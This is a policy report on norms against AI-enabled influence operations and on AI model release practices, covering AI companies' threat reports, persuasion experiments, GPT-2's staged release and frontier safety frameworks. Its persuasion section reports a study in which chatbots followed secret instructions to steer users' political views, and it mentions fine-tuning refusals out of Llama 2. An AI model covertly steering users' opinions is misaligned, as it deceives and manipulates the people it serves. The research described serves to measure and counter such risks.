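The Western fear of censorship, which also arose in the cyber talks, has a basis in law. Human rights law protects the right to receive information "regardless of frontiers", and the US Supreme Court ruled in 1965 that Americans may receive even communist propaganda from abroad without having to ask the post office to deliver it. The League of Nations' 1936 convention on broadcasting illustrates the risk of censorship. States that joined it promised to stop false broadcasts likely to harm international understanding. The Soviet Union ratified the convention in the 1980s with a reservation that supported its right to block foreign stations, and Britain, France, Australia and the Netherlands withdrew from the convention in the same decade.

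The two sides therefore endorse similar wording but mean different things by it. Western governments object mainly to the fake identity and would accept the same argument from an openly Russian newspaper, although the EU weakened this distinction when it banned the Russian state broadcaster RT in 2022. Russia and China also object to the content. A rule about the speaker's identity has a better chance of satisfying both camps because it would not address what the speaker may say.

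Western countries also disagree with one another. Republicans in the United States describe much of the work against disinformation as censorship, and in December 2025 the Trump administration barred several Europeans involved in that work from entering the country. In Germany, opponents make a similar charge. The government told parliament in October 2026 that its funding of projects against disinformation neither steers nor censors public debate, according to the Deutscher Bundestag's *Bundesregierung zum Kampf gegen Desinformation* (2026).

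### What covert campaigns look like

Most of the public evidence on AI-enabled campaigns comes from AI companies, which can read what their users type. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) describes the most extensive one. A user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister, and the model refused. OpenAI learned of the wider operation only because the same user later had ChatGPT edit status reports, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without its help. The reports described "cyber special operations" involving at least hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts. Their tactics included forging documents and impersonating American officials to intimidate critics abroad. The operators also ran AI models, especially Chinese ones, on their own computers, where no company could monitor their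 use.

Russian operators have used commercial models too. OpenAI banned accounts linked to Rybar, a Russian network whose operators generated batches of short comments for accounts that seemed to be in different parts of the world. In August, OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) reported a ban on accounts that promoted a supposed expert institute in Israel. According to Constantinescu's *OpenAI bans Russian ChatGPT accounts in influence operation* (2026), OpenAI reviewed 36 of the institute's articles and found that 34 were copied from elsewhere. In *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), Anthropic lists "state propaganda institutions" among those it caught misusing its models.

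In December 2025 Germany summoned the Russian ambassador and blamed Russia for Storm-1516, a campaign that had spread fake videos, some of them AI-generated, before the German election that February. Within days, the EU sanctioned people linked to the campaign. A year earlier, the US Treasury had sanctioned a Moscow organisation for using AI to fill a network of fake news sites before the 2024 American election. Russia denies interfering in either election.

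Few of these campaigns seem to have achieved much. In OpenAI's cases, some AI-generated posts got tens of thousands of views while others from the same batch got almost none. The posting account's popularity mattered more than the use of AI. The supposed institute in Israel had limited reach, though some of the associated Telegram channels had 10,000 to 20,000 followers.

Western countries and their allies also run covert campaigns. In October 2025 Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, described a network of more than 50 fake accounts on X that urged Iranians to overthrow their government. In June 2025, while Israel was bombing Evin prison in Tehran, the network posted what appeared to be an AI-generated video of the strike. Citizen Lab judged that the most likely operator was an Israeli government agency or a contractor it closely supervised. The US military used fake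 accounts in 2020 and 2021 to discredit Chinese vaccines in the Philippines, Reuters reported in 2024. Neither campaign concerned an election, so a norm limited to elections would not have covered them.

Company reports are a one-sided sample. OpenAI and Anthropic are American firms that compete with Chinese ones. They see only what happens on their own services, and they choose which cases to publish. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026), for example, exposes a Chinese network whose members posed as Americans and criticised new data centres in the United States, which OpenAI needs. The evidence may well be sound, and in 2024 OpenAI also exposed a campaign by an Israeli company. But Chinese diplomats can easily portray such reports as partisan, and Chinese AI companies publish few such reports about Western governments.

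### The offices that kept watch

The United States has closed or cut most of the offices that tracked foreign influence campaigns. The attorney general disbanded the FBI's foreign influence task force in February 2025, and the federal cybersecurity agency put staff who worked on election disinformation on leave the same month. In April the secretary of state, Marco Rubio, shut the successor to the State Department's Global Engagement Center, which had tracked foreign propaganda. In August the director of national intelligence announced deep cuts to a centre that coordinated the intelligence agencies' work on foreign influence.

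Rubio accused the State Department office of silencing Americans. Critics had long argued that federal officials pressed social media companies to remove lawful opinions, but former staff denied it. The Supreme Court dismissed the main lawsuit over such pressure in 2024 without deciding whether the officials had acted lawfully.

Other countries have moved in the opposite direction. France has had an agency for detecting foreign digital interference, VIGINUM, since 2021, and Sweden set up a psychological defence agency in 2022. In November 2025, the European Commission announced a centre to connect national efforts. None of these can replace American intelligence. In terms of Axelrod's game, the American cuts lower both the chance that anyone sees a violation and the chance that the United States punishes it.

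### What AI can do in an open argument

How much a norm matters depends partly on how well the forbidden practice works. The most thorough test so far comes from Oxford University and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies AI risks. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) compared the persuasiveness of leading AI models and skilled people in four experiments with 6,923 participants. In three of them, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for a median of 14 minutes and rated it again. Nobody told them whether their partner was a person or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

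AI moved opinions by about 13 points more than the control conversation did. Every group of human persuaders did worse, even with cash prizes of up to £1,000 for the best in most of the groups:

| Human persuaders | Their effect (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
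| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The debaters, who included four world champions, had chosen the topics and researched them for about eight hours each. Most returned for eight hours of coaching with the AI that had beaten them, and still lost by 4.1 points. The AI normally wrote almost 300 words at once. The debaters' disadvantage disappeared only when the researchers slowed it to human speed, with replies of about 55 words after a minute and a half.

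The advantage seems to come from the amount of information. Unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation and the slowed version about 12, and groups that made more claims persuaded more people. False claims worked about as well as true ones, and participants were almost completely unable to tell which partners had given them false information.

In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, canvassers from a firm that used to raise money for the charity increased the average donation by about 7 pence, and AI increased it by 21 pence.

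Most of these effects faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed participants from the first three experiments again five to ten months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders was too small to detect. The donation effect had disappeared after four and a half months. The participants had also agreed to take part in a political conversation for pay, which few voters would do.

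Opinions about well-known candidates are harder to move than opinions about policies. According to AEI's *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion*, a chatbot in one study of the 2024 American election shifted likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Kamala Harris on a 100-point scale after about six minutes, roughly four times the average effect of television-era campaign advertising in earlier elections. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven models on 19,145 people and found that the models also outperformed standard campaign advertisements.

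### Eight weeks of hidden persuasion

A company that secretly instructed its chatbot to steer opinion would face a different problem, because users mostly ask about other things. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, built a working chatbot service to measure the effect of such steering. They recruited registered voters in three American states, gave them four weeks to get used to the service and then randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups.

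For eight weeks, one group used a chatbot with secret instructions to argue against their view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject fitted naturally. The other two groups used an ordinary chatbot. At the end, one of those groups had a single conversation in which an AI openly argued against their view. The researchers chose basic income because few Americans hold firm views on it and it connects to everyday topics such as jobs and money.

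The hidden arguments moved support for a payment of $1,500 a month by about 1 percentage point, which was within the margin of error. The open conversation moved it by 21 points. A more sensitive index of three questions did show a small effect from the hidden arguments, of 0.034 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely opinions vary). The open conversation's effect on the same index was 0.36, about ten times as large.

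Part of the explanation is that the chatbot seldom found an opening. It mentioned basic income in only 3.4 per cent of conversations, and 40 per cent of the group never saw a mention, even though the researchers added economic news and suggested topics after five weeks to create more openings. Secret instructions raised the share of people who received at least one argument for the assigned side by 51 percentage points. Dividing the overall effect by that share gives the effect on people whom the instructions actually reached:

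0.034 ÷ 0.51 ≈ 0.07 standard deviations.

This is still only a fifth of the open conversation's effect, so rarity cannot be the whole explanation. The hidden arguments were also shorter, with a median of 54 words per conversation compared with 212 in the open one.

Users in the secret group were slightly more likely than the ordinary chatbot's users to call their chatbot biased, and slightly less willing to keep using it. A company that made its chatbot argue harder to get a bigger effect would probably lose more users.

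The real danger could be larger or smaller than the experiment suggests. Participants were paid to hold ten conversations a week, and they would probably have been harder to persuade on a more contested issue. But the researchers changed only the chatbot's instructions, whereas a company could train a model specifically to persuade and keep using it for years. Two commercial models, Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek V3.2, carried out the secret instructions, so model refusals were not much of an obstacle.

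### What a ban on covert use would miss

These results may favor a norm against secret steering. Companies may find the practice easy to give up if it hardly works and annoys customers, just as strong armies found gas easy to give up. Secret persuasion can also be detected, because it has to appear in a chatbot's answers. Velez and colleagues suggest that independent auditors could ask a chatbot the same questions repeatedly and look for a change.

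But a covert practice can hide either its purpose or the identity of whoever is behind it. The chatbot in the American experiment hid its purpose by slipping arguments into conversations about other things. State operators more often hide their identity, using fake accounts that argue quite openly about politics while posing as local citizens. The British experiments, in which AI was very persuasive, are closer to this second case because participants knew the topic but not who or what was arguing with them. So the weak result for hidden purposes is not evidence that hidden identities are harmless.

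If the 1-point figure were exact, a company that secretly steered ten million users for eight weeks would change about 100,000 opinions. An operator that argued with people openly would need about 480,000 conversations to change as many, at least in the short run. AI can produce that many conversations cheaply, so the operator's main problem would be getting people to take part.

Requiring AI to identify itself would not reduce its influence much either. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which labels on AI-generated messages did not make them less persuasive. Stanford Graduate School of Business' *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?* describes experiments in which people were more open to opposing views when they believed an AI had written them. These findings undercut any promise that labels will protect elections from persuasion. The case for disclosure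 is instead that people are entitled to know who is trying to influence them and can then hold that party responsible for lies.

### Which norm has the best prospects

| Sign of strength | No covert state AI campaigns in foreign elections | No AI posing as a real person | No AI designed to exploit weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated acceptance | Broad support for non-interference, but no shared meaning | Growing, with disclosure or labelling rules in the EU, China and some American states | Limited, mainly the EU and draft Chinese rules |
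| Compliance | Poor among several major powers | Poor among criminals and state operators, better among large developers | Mostly invisible to outsiders |
| Implementation in law and practice | Monitoring offices in Europe, cuts in the United States | Fraud laws, labels and watermarks, but courts have struck down some deepfake laws | EU fines available since August 2025 |
| Reaction of others to violations | Sanctions, mostly by rivals, and account bans | Prosecutions, fines and account bans | Private lawsuits, little reaction between states |

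The norm against state campaigns addresses the most serious international harm, but it has the worst prospects. The states that would have to comply run the campaigns themselves, can deny involvement, and disagree about what interference means. The norm against exploiting weakness could spread through consumer law, since governments could copy each other's rules without negotiating a treaty. China published draft rules in December 2025 that would forbid humanlike chatbots to manipulate users emotionally, and California has required safeguards for companion chatbots since January 2026. But courts would have to decide case by case what counts as exploitation, and companies earn money from products that people find hard to put down.

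The norm against posing as a real person is the most promising. Impersonation for gain is already a crime almost everywhere, so supporters can build the new rule on an existing one. Governments can also agree to require labels on AI-generated content even when their reasons differ. China has required them since September 2025, in large part to control information, and the EU requires them to protect consumers. Every government also has an interest in the rule because criminals use AI to impersonate people. OpenAI's February report describes scammers, probably in Cambodia, who used ChatGPT to pose as American lawyers and law enforcement officers and steal from people who had already lost money to fraud.

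This norm has weaknesses too. Satirists imitate politicians, and dissidents need false names, so the rule would have to target deception by AI and leave anonymous human speech alone. Operators can avoid labels by running open-weight models that don't add them. Intelligence services have long used false identities and will want an exemption. The Xi–Obama agreement similarly did not restrict spying for national security. Exempting intelligence services would permit most of the state campaigns that OpenAI and Citizen Lab have described.

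Governments could start more narrowly by promising not to use AI to imitate another country's leaders or election officials. In the summer of 2025, someone used an AI copy of US Secretary of State Marco Rubio's voice to contact three foreign ministers. Such a promise would protect the people who have to agree to it, and the person imitated could usually expose a breach the same day.

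## How AI developers began to set norms for releasing models, 2019–2024

Labels and refusals restrain manipulators only while a company runs the model itself, because anyone who downloads an open-weight model can remove both. Preventing manipulation therefore depends heavily on release practice, meaning how a developer decides when, to whom and with what safeguards to make a model available. For years, the law placed few limits on these decisions. The EU's AI Act began to impose duties on developers of general-purpose models only in August 2025, six years after companies started arguing about release.

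In the meantime only norms could restrain a developer whose decision affected everyone else. A company that offers a model through its own website can add a filter or shut the model down when it finds a problem, but it cannot recall a model's weights (the numbers learned in training) after publishing them.

### GPT-2 and staged release

On 14 February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could continue almost any opening text for several coherent paragraphs. AI researchers commonly published their models along with their papers, but *Better language models and their implications* (2019) explained that OpenAI would withhold the full version, which had 1.5 billion parameters, because people might use it to write misleading news, impersonate others or automate spam. OpenAI did publish a technical paper and a version about a twelfth of the size.

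OpenAI called this "an experiment in responsible disclosure". It admitted that it was unsure of the decision and that other researchers could reproduce the model. It wanted to give the field time to discuss publication norms, and hoped to provide a case study for later decisions. "Responsible disclosure" comes from computer security, where someone who finds a flaw tells the manufacturer privately and publishes the details once a fix is ready. Borrowing the term was a form of grafting, but the old rule fitted the new case badly because nobody could fix the public's tendency to believe convincing text. There was therefore no obvious moment when publishing GPT-2 would become safe.

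In May 2019 OpenAI chose a staged release for GPT-2, publishing larger versions one at a time and studying the effects of each before releasing the next.

| Date in 2019 | Parameters | OpenAI's reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million | Researchers could experiment with a much weaker model |
| May | 355 million | Many others could already train a model this capable |
| August | 774 million | Outside partners would study its effects before the last step |
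| 5 November | 1.5 billion | No strong evidence of misuse had appeared |

OpenAI's early posts give slightly lower figures for the first three sizes. The last date comes from The Next Web's *Remember that scary AI text-generator that was too dangerous to release?* (2019), whose headline reflects the press coverage throughout that year.

OpenAI gave four research organisations early access to GPT-2. One of them, Cornell University, asked people to rate the credibility of the model's writing out of ten. The full model scored 6.91 and the 774-million-parameter version 6.72, so OpenAI reasoned that publishing the full model would add little. But the 355-million-parameter version had scored 6.07, and comparing each model only with the previous release obscured the larger total increase in credibility. Another partner, the Middlebury Institute, showed that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write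 propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadism.

### The students who copied it

By August 2019 OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, none of which had published a full-sized copy. Some developers followed OpenAI's example. Hugging Face held back a large model, and the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington held back a large version of Grover, a similar text generator. AI21 Labs, an Israeli start-up, published only a version of its model that was as large as those already public. OpenAI concluded that coordination was "difficult, but possible".

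Within days, two master's students at Brown University published a full-sized copy of GPT-2. *OpenGPT-2*, by Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues, puts the price of training it at about $50,000 of cloud computing, which Google provided. The students had never worked on language models before and adapted much of their code from Grover. They argued that delaying a release protects people only if the model is hard to replicate, and that defenders needed such models to detect machine-written text. They had tried several times to reach OpenAI's researchers about technical details, without success. OpenAI, in turn, often did not know whom to contact at other organisations about unreleased work.

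Holding back a model that several groups can build requires nearly all of them to agree. Suppose each of six groups independently has a 10 per cent chance of deciding to publish. The chance that at least one does so is

1 − 0.9⁶ ≈ 47 per cent,

and with twenty groups it is 88 per cent. Real groups influence one another, so the figures are only illustrative. But the decision tends to fall to whichever group worries least about the harm, a problem that the philosopher Nick Bostrom and colleagues named the unilateralist's curse.

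### What critics and supporters concluded

Jack Clark worked on the GPT-2 release at OpenAI and later co-founded Anthropic. In *Import AI 375* (2024), he recalled that critics saw the decision to initially withhold the full model as odd marketing, an offence against academic openness, or the work of young people who did not understand the world they were making claims about. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019), published on the machine learning site fast.ai, set out a case for release without claiming to know the right answer, and agreed that judging malicious uses takes people from several fields. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* defended the decision on the grounds that fake media had never been so easy to make, at a time when people relied heavily on social media for the truth.

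According to Clark, every misuse that OpenAI listed eventually happened, but mostly years later, with much better models and with less serious effects so far. He also estimated that the cost of training GPT-2 had fallen from about $50,000 to about $250 in five years, which made lasting control of a model like it impossible.

Clark suspects that withholding GPT-2 produced more copies of it, because people saw OpenAI break a norm and wanted to correct that. Nobody can test this, and Grover, one of his three examples, fits poorly because its makers also held back their largest versions. Still, he is probably right that researchers in 2019 expected openness from one another. OpenAI broke with that expectation, and the Brown students defended it by publishing what OpenAI had withheld. In 2023 people were still downloading the students' dataset almost 500,000 times a month, according to Brown University's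 *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students* (2023).

### Publication norms and paid access

OpenAI had meanwhile taken the question to the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that large technology companies founded in 2016. After two years of meetings, the Partnership published *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021), which made six recommendations. Researchers should explain the purpose of their work, report how much computing it used and discuss its possible consequences. Research leaders should review those consequences earlier and praise staff who identify harmful ones. Conferences should consider consequences in peer review and set up a separate process for risky papers.

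The Partnership on AI found no existing consensus among researchers. Some thought the consequences of their work were not their concern, and others felt responsible but did not know what to do. Those who agreed on the goal often disagreed strongly about how to balance openness against harm. The Partnership's recommendations also dealt more with research papers than with models, although a model's weights are usually much more useful to a criminal than a paper describing it.

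*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a Stanford report, proposed that a neutral board choose who gets early access during a staged release. OpenAI had chosen its own partners. Testers chosen by a developer may fear losing access if they publish unflattering results, and a board would remove that fear.

Commercial practice moved faster than these proposals. In June 2020 OpenAI began to sell access to its models through an API, which lets customers send text to a model on the company's computers and receive its answer. Customers never hold the model's weights, so the company can watch for abuse and cut off offenders. It can also charge them, which makes it hard to tell caution from self-interest. Over the next two years, OpenAI learned that misuse often took different forms from those it had feared most.

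In June 2022 Cohere, OpenAI and AI21 Labs, which all sold access to their language models, published joint recommendations. *Best practices for deploying language models* (OpenAI, 2022) advises developers to forbid harmful uses and enforce the ban, test their models and document known weaknesses, and share what they learn about misuse. Anthropic, Google and Microsoft sent supporting statements. The three companies hoped the principles would also suit developers who publish their models' weights. But the enforcement tools they listed, such as limits on use, content filters and monitoring for unusual activity, work only if users reach the model through a company's service.

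### LLaMA and the spread of open weights

Many developers preferred to release their models openly. In July 2022 a collaboration of more than a thousand researchers published BLOOM, a model about the size of OpenAI's best at the time. A month later Stability AI tried to release its image generator, Stable Diffusion, cautiously by running it on its own servers before publishing the weights. Someone leaked the weights after 12 days, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

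In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models with 7 to 65 billion parameters, and offered the weights to researchers who applied and agreed not to use them commercially. About a week later someone posted a download link on the forum 4chan. Meta asked websites to remove copies, but could not recover them all. Volunteers soon had the smallest model running on laptops, and a Stanford team spent less than $600 turning it into a chatbot. In June two US senators wrote to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, to criticise the company's weak safeguards.

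The person who leaked LLaMA had broken Meta's terms, but Meta responded by becoming more open. In July 2023, within five months of the leak, it published Llama 2, which almost anyone could download and use commercially, although companies with more than 700 million monthly users needed its permission.

### The case for openness

Independent researchers can examine a downloaded model's inner workings and repeat each other's tests, and the developer cannot cut off a critic's access. Smaller companies can build products without paying a rival or asking its permission, so control of the technology is less concentrated. Meta also gained, because free models weakened competitors that sold access.

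Open weights may matter most in poorer countries. They let a hospital run a model on its own computers without sending patients' records abroad, and *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* points out that people can adapt some open models to languages with few written texts. But openness doesn't guarantee good results. In a 2024 test covering 16 African languages, which Clark describes, OpenAI's closed GPT-4o averaged 48.1 and Meta's open Llama 3 averaged 25.5.

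Defenders of openness also ask what a model adds to the tools criminals already have. In early 2024 the research institute RAND reported that teams planning a mock biological attack did about as well with the internet alone as with a language model's help. That July an American government agency advised monitoring open-weight models but not restricting them yet. GPT-2's history supports this view, because its developers expected harm sooner than it came.

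### The case for restriction

When nobody knows how dangerous a model is, erring toward delay is safer than erring toward release, as long as the delay is short and others are not about to publish something equivalent. The developer can still publish the model later but cannot take it back once it is out. Testing before release reduces the uncertainty but cannot remove it, because users keep adding tools and training for years.

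Safeguards also fail once people have the weights. In 2023 researchers removed most of the refusals from the largest Llama 2 chatbot for less than $200. Comparing a new model with existing tools can also mislead, because each open model becomes one of the tools used to judge the next. Open image generators had already done serious harm. Clark notes that abuse of synthetic images rose once Stable Diffusion and similar tools became easy to use. By 2023 the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, was finding that offenders used open image models to make child abuse images on their own computers, where no company could see them.

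Defenders and critics of openness disagreed less about GPT-2 or Llama 2 than about later models. The published evidence mostly favoured openness for the language models of 2023 and 2024, but it did not show what to do about a model that clearly helped people build weapons. Many defenders of openness accepted that such a model could exist. The difficulty was deciding who would set the limit and how a developer would know that a model had exceeded it.

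### What companies promised in Seoul

Governments tried to get companies to draw that line themselves. Britain had hosted a summit on AI safety in November 2023, and at the next one, in Seoul on 21 May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. "Frontier AI" refers to the most capable general-purpose models. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces the text, under which each company promised to:

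- assess a model's risks before deploying it and, where appropriate, before and during training;
- set thresholds at which severe risks "would be deemed intolerable" without adequate safeguards, and explain how it chose them;
- go further with a model only if it judges that safeguards will keep the remaining risk below the thresholds and, if they cannot, "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all";
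- publish a safety framework setting this out before the following summit, in France.

A company might, for example, set a threshold at a model that enables an untrained person to make a known biological weapon. It could perhaps keep the risk tolerable by running the model on its own servers, blocking requests for help with such weapons and banning users who persist. If it published the model's weights, users could remove the blocks. A strict reading of the promise would therefore forbid publishing such a model. But this ban is not explicit in the commitments, which mention weights only where companies promise to protect proprietary and unreleased ones.

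This silence allowed companies with opposite release practices to sign. In the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, Nick Clegg of Meta praised "democratizing access" to AI, and the head of Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute restated the institute's commitment to open models. Two months later, Meta published the weights of Llama 3.1, then its largest model.

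The signatories also kept wide discretion. Each company sets its own thresholds, with outside advice, and judges whether its models have crossed them. It may change its approach if it explains why, and may withhold sensitive commercial information from the public. The commitments provide for no inspectors or penalties. Four developers had agreed at the earlier British summit to let governments test models before release, but Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* cites a report that three of them had not done so by late April 2024. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio welcomed the Seoul commitments but said regulation would have to accompany them.

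### Who signed and who did not

Nine of the sixteen companies were American: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The others were Cohere from Canada, Mistral AI from France, Naver and Samsung from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu from China. MLex (2025) reported that the American companies Nvidia and Magic and the Chinese companies MiniMax and 01.ai joined them in February 2025.

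DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, which all published strong open-weight models, did not sign. Neither did Stability AI or AI21 Labs, although AI21 had helped write the 2022 recommendations. The organisers had approached Chinese companies before the summit, according to *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025).

In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, made a similar pledge at home to test for severe threats and be open about their models' abilities and limits, sometimes in wording identical to Seoul's. Singer argues that ideas about governance last longer in China if officials can trace them to Chinese roots, so a domestic version may be a way of adopting a foreign norm. The pledge also mentions safety measures for open-source projects, but it puts much less weight on red lines than Seoul's does, perhaps because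 the government did not want to appear to hold back its AI industry. An earlier pledge by the same industry alliance laid the groundwork for Chinese regulations on deepfakes and recommendation algorithms, so this one may matter more than its voluntary status suggests.

### How far the norm had emerged

By the end of 2024, developers had mostly accepted the norm that they should assess severe risks and publish a policy for dealing with them. A norm against publishing the weights of dangerous models was much weaker.

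| Sign of strength | Assess severe risks and publish a policy | Do not publish dangerous weights |
|---|---|---|
| Stated acceptance | Sixteen companies in Seoul, and a looser pledge by seventeen in China | At most implied by the Seoul promise, and disputed |
| Compliance | Several leading developers had published policies before the deadline | Hard to judge, with no agreement on which models were too dangerous |
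| Implementation in law and practice | Company policies since 2023, with legal duties still to come in the EU | Some companies kept weights private, often for commercial reasons too |
| Reaction of others to violations | Criticism, but no penalties | A senators' letter after the LLaMA leak |

The norm on risk policies fits the emergence stage of Finnemore and Sikkink's life cycle fairly well. OpenAI and later the British and South Korean governments acted as norm entrepreneurs, working through the Partnership on AI and the summits. An Amazon executive described the Seoul commitments as the result of years of effort to establish "global norms". Companies had begun to act before governments asked. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* reports that the first of them published such policies in September 2023 and that twelve eventually did so.

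Unlike Finnemore and Sikkink's norm entrepreneurs, the companies wrote the rules they would have to follow. The landmine campaigners asked governments to give up a specific weapon, whereas each company at Seoul could decide what it would have to give up and when. That made the promise easy to sign, but it left other developers with no common standard for judging whether a particular release violated it.

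The number of signatories also does not show that the norm was near a tipping point. The one-third figure applies to states, and there is no fixed list of AI developers from which to calculate the sixteen signatories' share. The signatories included most of the leading developers of the time, but a norm on model weights also depends on the capable developers that did not sign.

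## Release norms under competition and government pressure, 2025–2026

At the Seoul summit, AI companies promised to publish safety frameworks by February 2025 and to hold back any model whose severe risks they could not keep below their own thresholds. Most published a framework, but the leading developers have since made their promise to hold back models depend partly on what their rivals do. Governments have also begun to decide whether some models can be released.

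### Who kept the Seoul promises

Twenty companies had signed by early 2025. In December 2025 METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, counted twelve published frameworks, ten of them from the sixteen original signatories. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) also gives a total of twelve. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six signatories that had published nothing: 01.ai, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's framework covered AI that runs on its devices.

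The promise covered both developing and deploying a model, but some of the published frameworks leave out part of it. METR found conditions for halting deployment in nine of the twelve frameworks and for halting development in eight. Only the frameworks from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and G42 had both. These six companies make up fewer than a third of the signatories.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) suggests that signing the Seoul commitments made little difference among the weaker companies. A panel of seven experts graded nine developers on their safety frameworks, with marks from B− for Anthropic to F. Two signatories, Zhipu (now Z.ai) and Mistral, got a D− and an F respectively. Alibaba and DeepSeek, which had not signed, got the same two grades. The institute campaigns for stricter rules on AI, but anyone can check whether a company has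 published a framework.

Outsiders judge whether a company follows its framework mainly from the safety report it publishes with each new model, and several reports came late or not at all. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 and published a short report about three weeks later. Sixty British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its Seoul promises, which it denied. OpenAI published no report for GPT-4.1 that April, saying it was not a frontier model. xAI had only a draft framework by the February deadline and missed its own date for the final version. It launched Grok 4 in July without a safety report, then published the report and the final framework in August. Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic criticised xAI publicly, but nobody penalised it.

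### How the promise to stop became conditional

Anthropic published the first of these frameworks, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. PC Gamer quotes the original commitment, which "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety work fell behind.

Anthropic loosened some details over the next two years. In October 2024 it lengthened the interval between full risk assessments from three months to six, saying the shorter one had forced staff to test often instead of thoroughly. In May 2025 it decided that its security standard for dangerous models no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing them. Eight days later it released the first model covered by that standard. Anthropic argued that the change did not affect the risk much because so few employees could steal a model. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the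 blogger Zvi Mowshowitz concludes that the company changed its requirements "somewhat when inconvenient".

The largest change came on 24 February 2026, when Anthropic (2026) released the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the old version required safeguards for each level of capability and committed Anthropic to pause if they were not ready. The new version separates what Anthropic will do whatever its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic does not promise to follow the industry-wide recommendations if its rivals do not. Firstpost reports that the company blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

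The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic adds that this has not happened yet. It also describes its earlier commitments as applying regardless of what other developers did. This overstates how much the policy changed, because a footnote in the October 2024 version already allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a rival passed a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards.

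OpenAI had added a similar exception in April 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that the company would consider releasing a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one. Previously, it would release nothing above "medium risk". That limit applied to the risk that remained after safeguards, so the exception for rivals was a more important change than allowing models with dangerous abilities but strong protections.

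In the same update, OpenAI stopped treating mass manipulation as a danger to test for before release. The company said it would instead address the risk by monitoring users and through its terms of service, which restrict political campaigning and lobbying. Google DeepMind still lists harmful manipulation among the risks that can delay a release.

The Future of Life Institute says that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or withdrawn pledges to pause unilaterally. They are four of the six signatories whose frameworks had covered halting both development and deployment. The institute did not grade the other two, Microsoft and G42.

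### Three clauses compared

The three leading developers make different allowances in case a rival releases a dangerous model without safeguards. OpenAI was still applying its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) in September 2026, although it had announced a rewrite in August. METR's *Published company policies* lists the July 2026 version of Anthropic's policy as the latest. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) dates from April.

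| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| What sets off the clause | A rival releases a model with dangerous abilities and without comparable safeguards, and OpenAI confirms it | Risk across the industry is high, and Anthropic's case for going ahead rests partly on what rivals do | Similarly capable public models have few safeguards |
| What may change | The safeguards OpenAI requires for that kind of danger | Whether Anthropic goes ahead without meeting its industry-wide recommendations | Whether Google accepts the risk of releasing |
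| What limits the change | Overall risk must not rise meaningfully, and OpenAI must stay more protective than the rival | Anthropic keeps its existing protections against known chemical and biological weapons | Google weighs other factors too, such as how well its safeguards work |
| Who must agree or be told | OpenAI must acknowledge the change publicly | The board and a separate trust must approve if the comparison plays a major role, and Anthropic must publish its reasoning | The clause names no special approval or announcement |

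Anthropic also promises to delay in two situations. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match a "highly capable" model, it will hold that model back until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that every competitor near that level is safe, it will wait until it can match their safety. "Highly capable" means, roughly, that the model could replace all of Anthropic's researchers at a competitive price or has helped double the pace of AI progress. Neither promise covers a close race against a careless rival, which is the case that originally worried Anthropic. Since April 2026 the policy has stated that the company may still pause in such a case and would "strongly consider" doing so.

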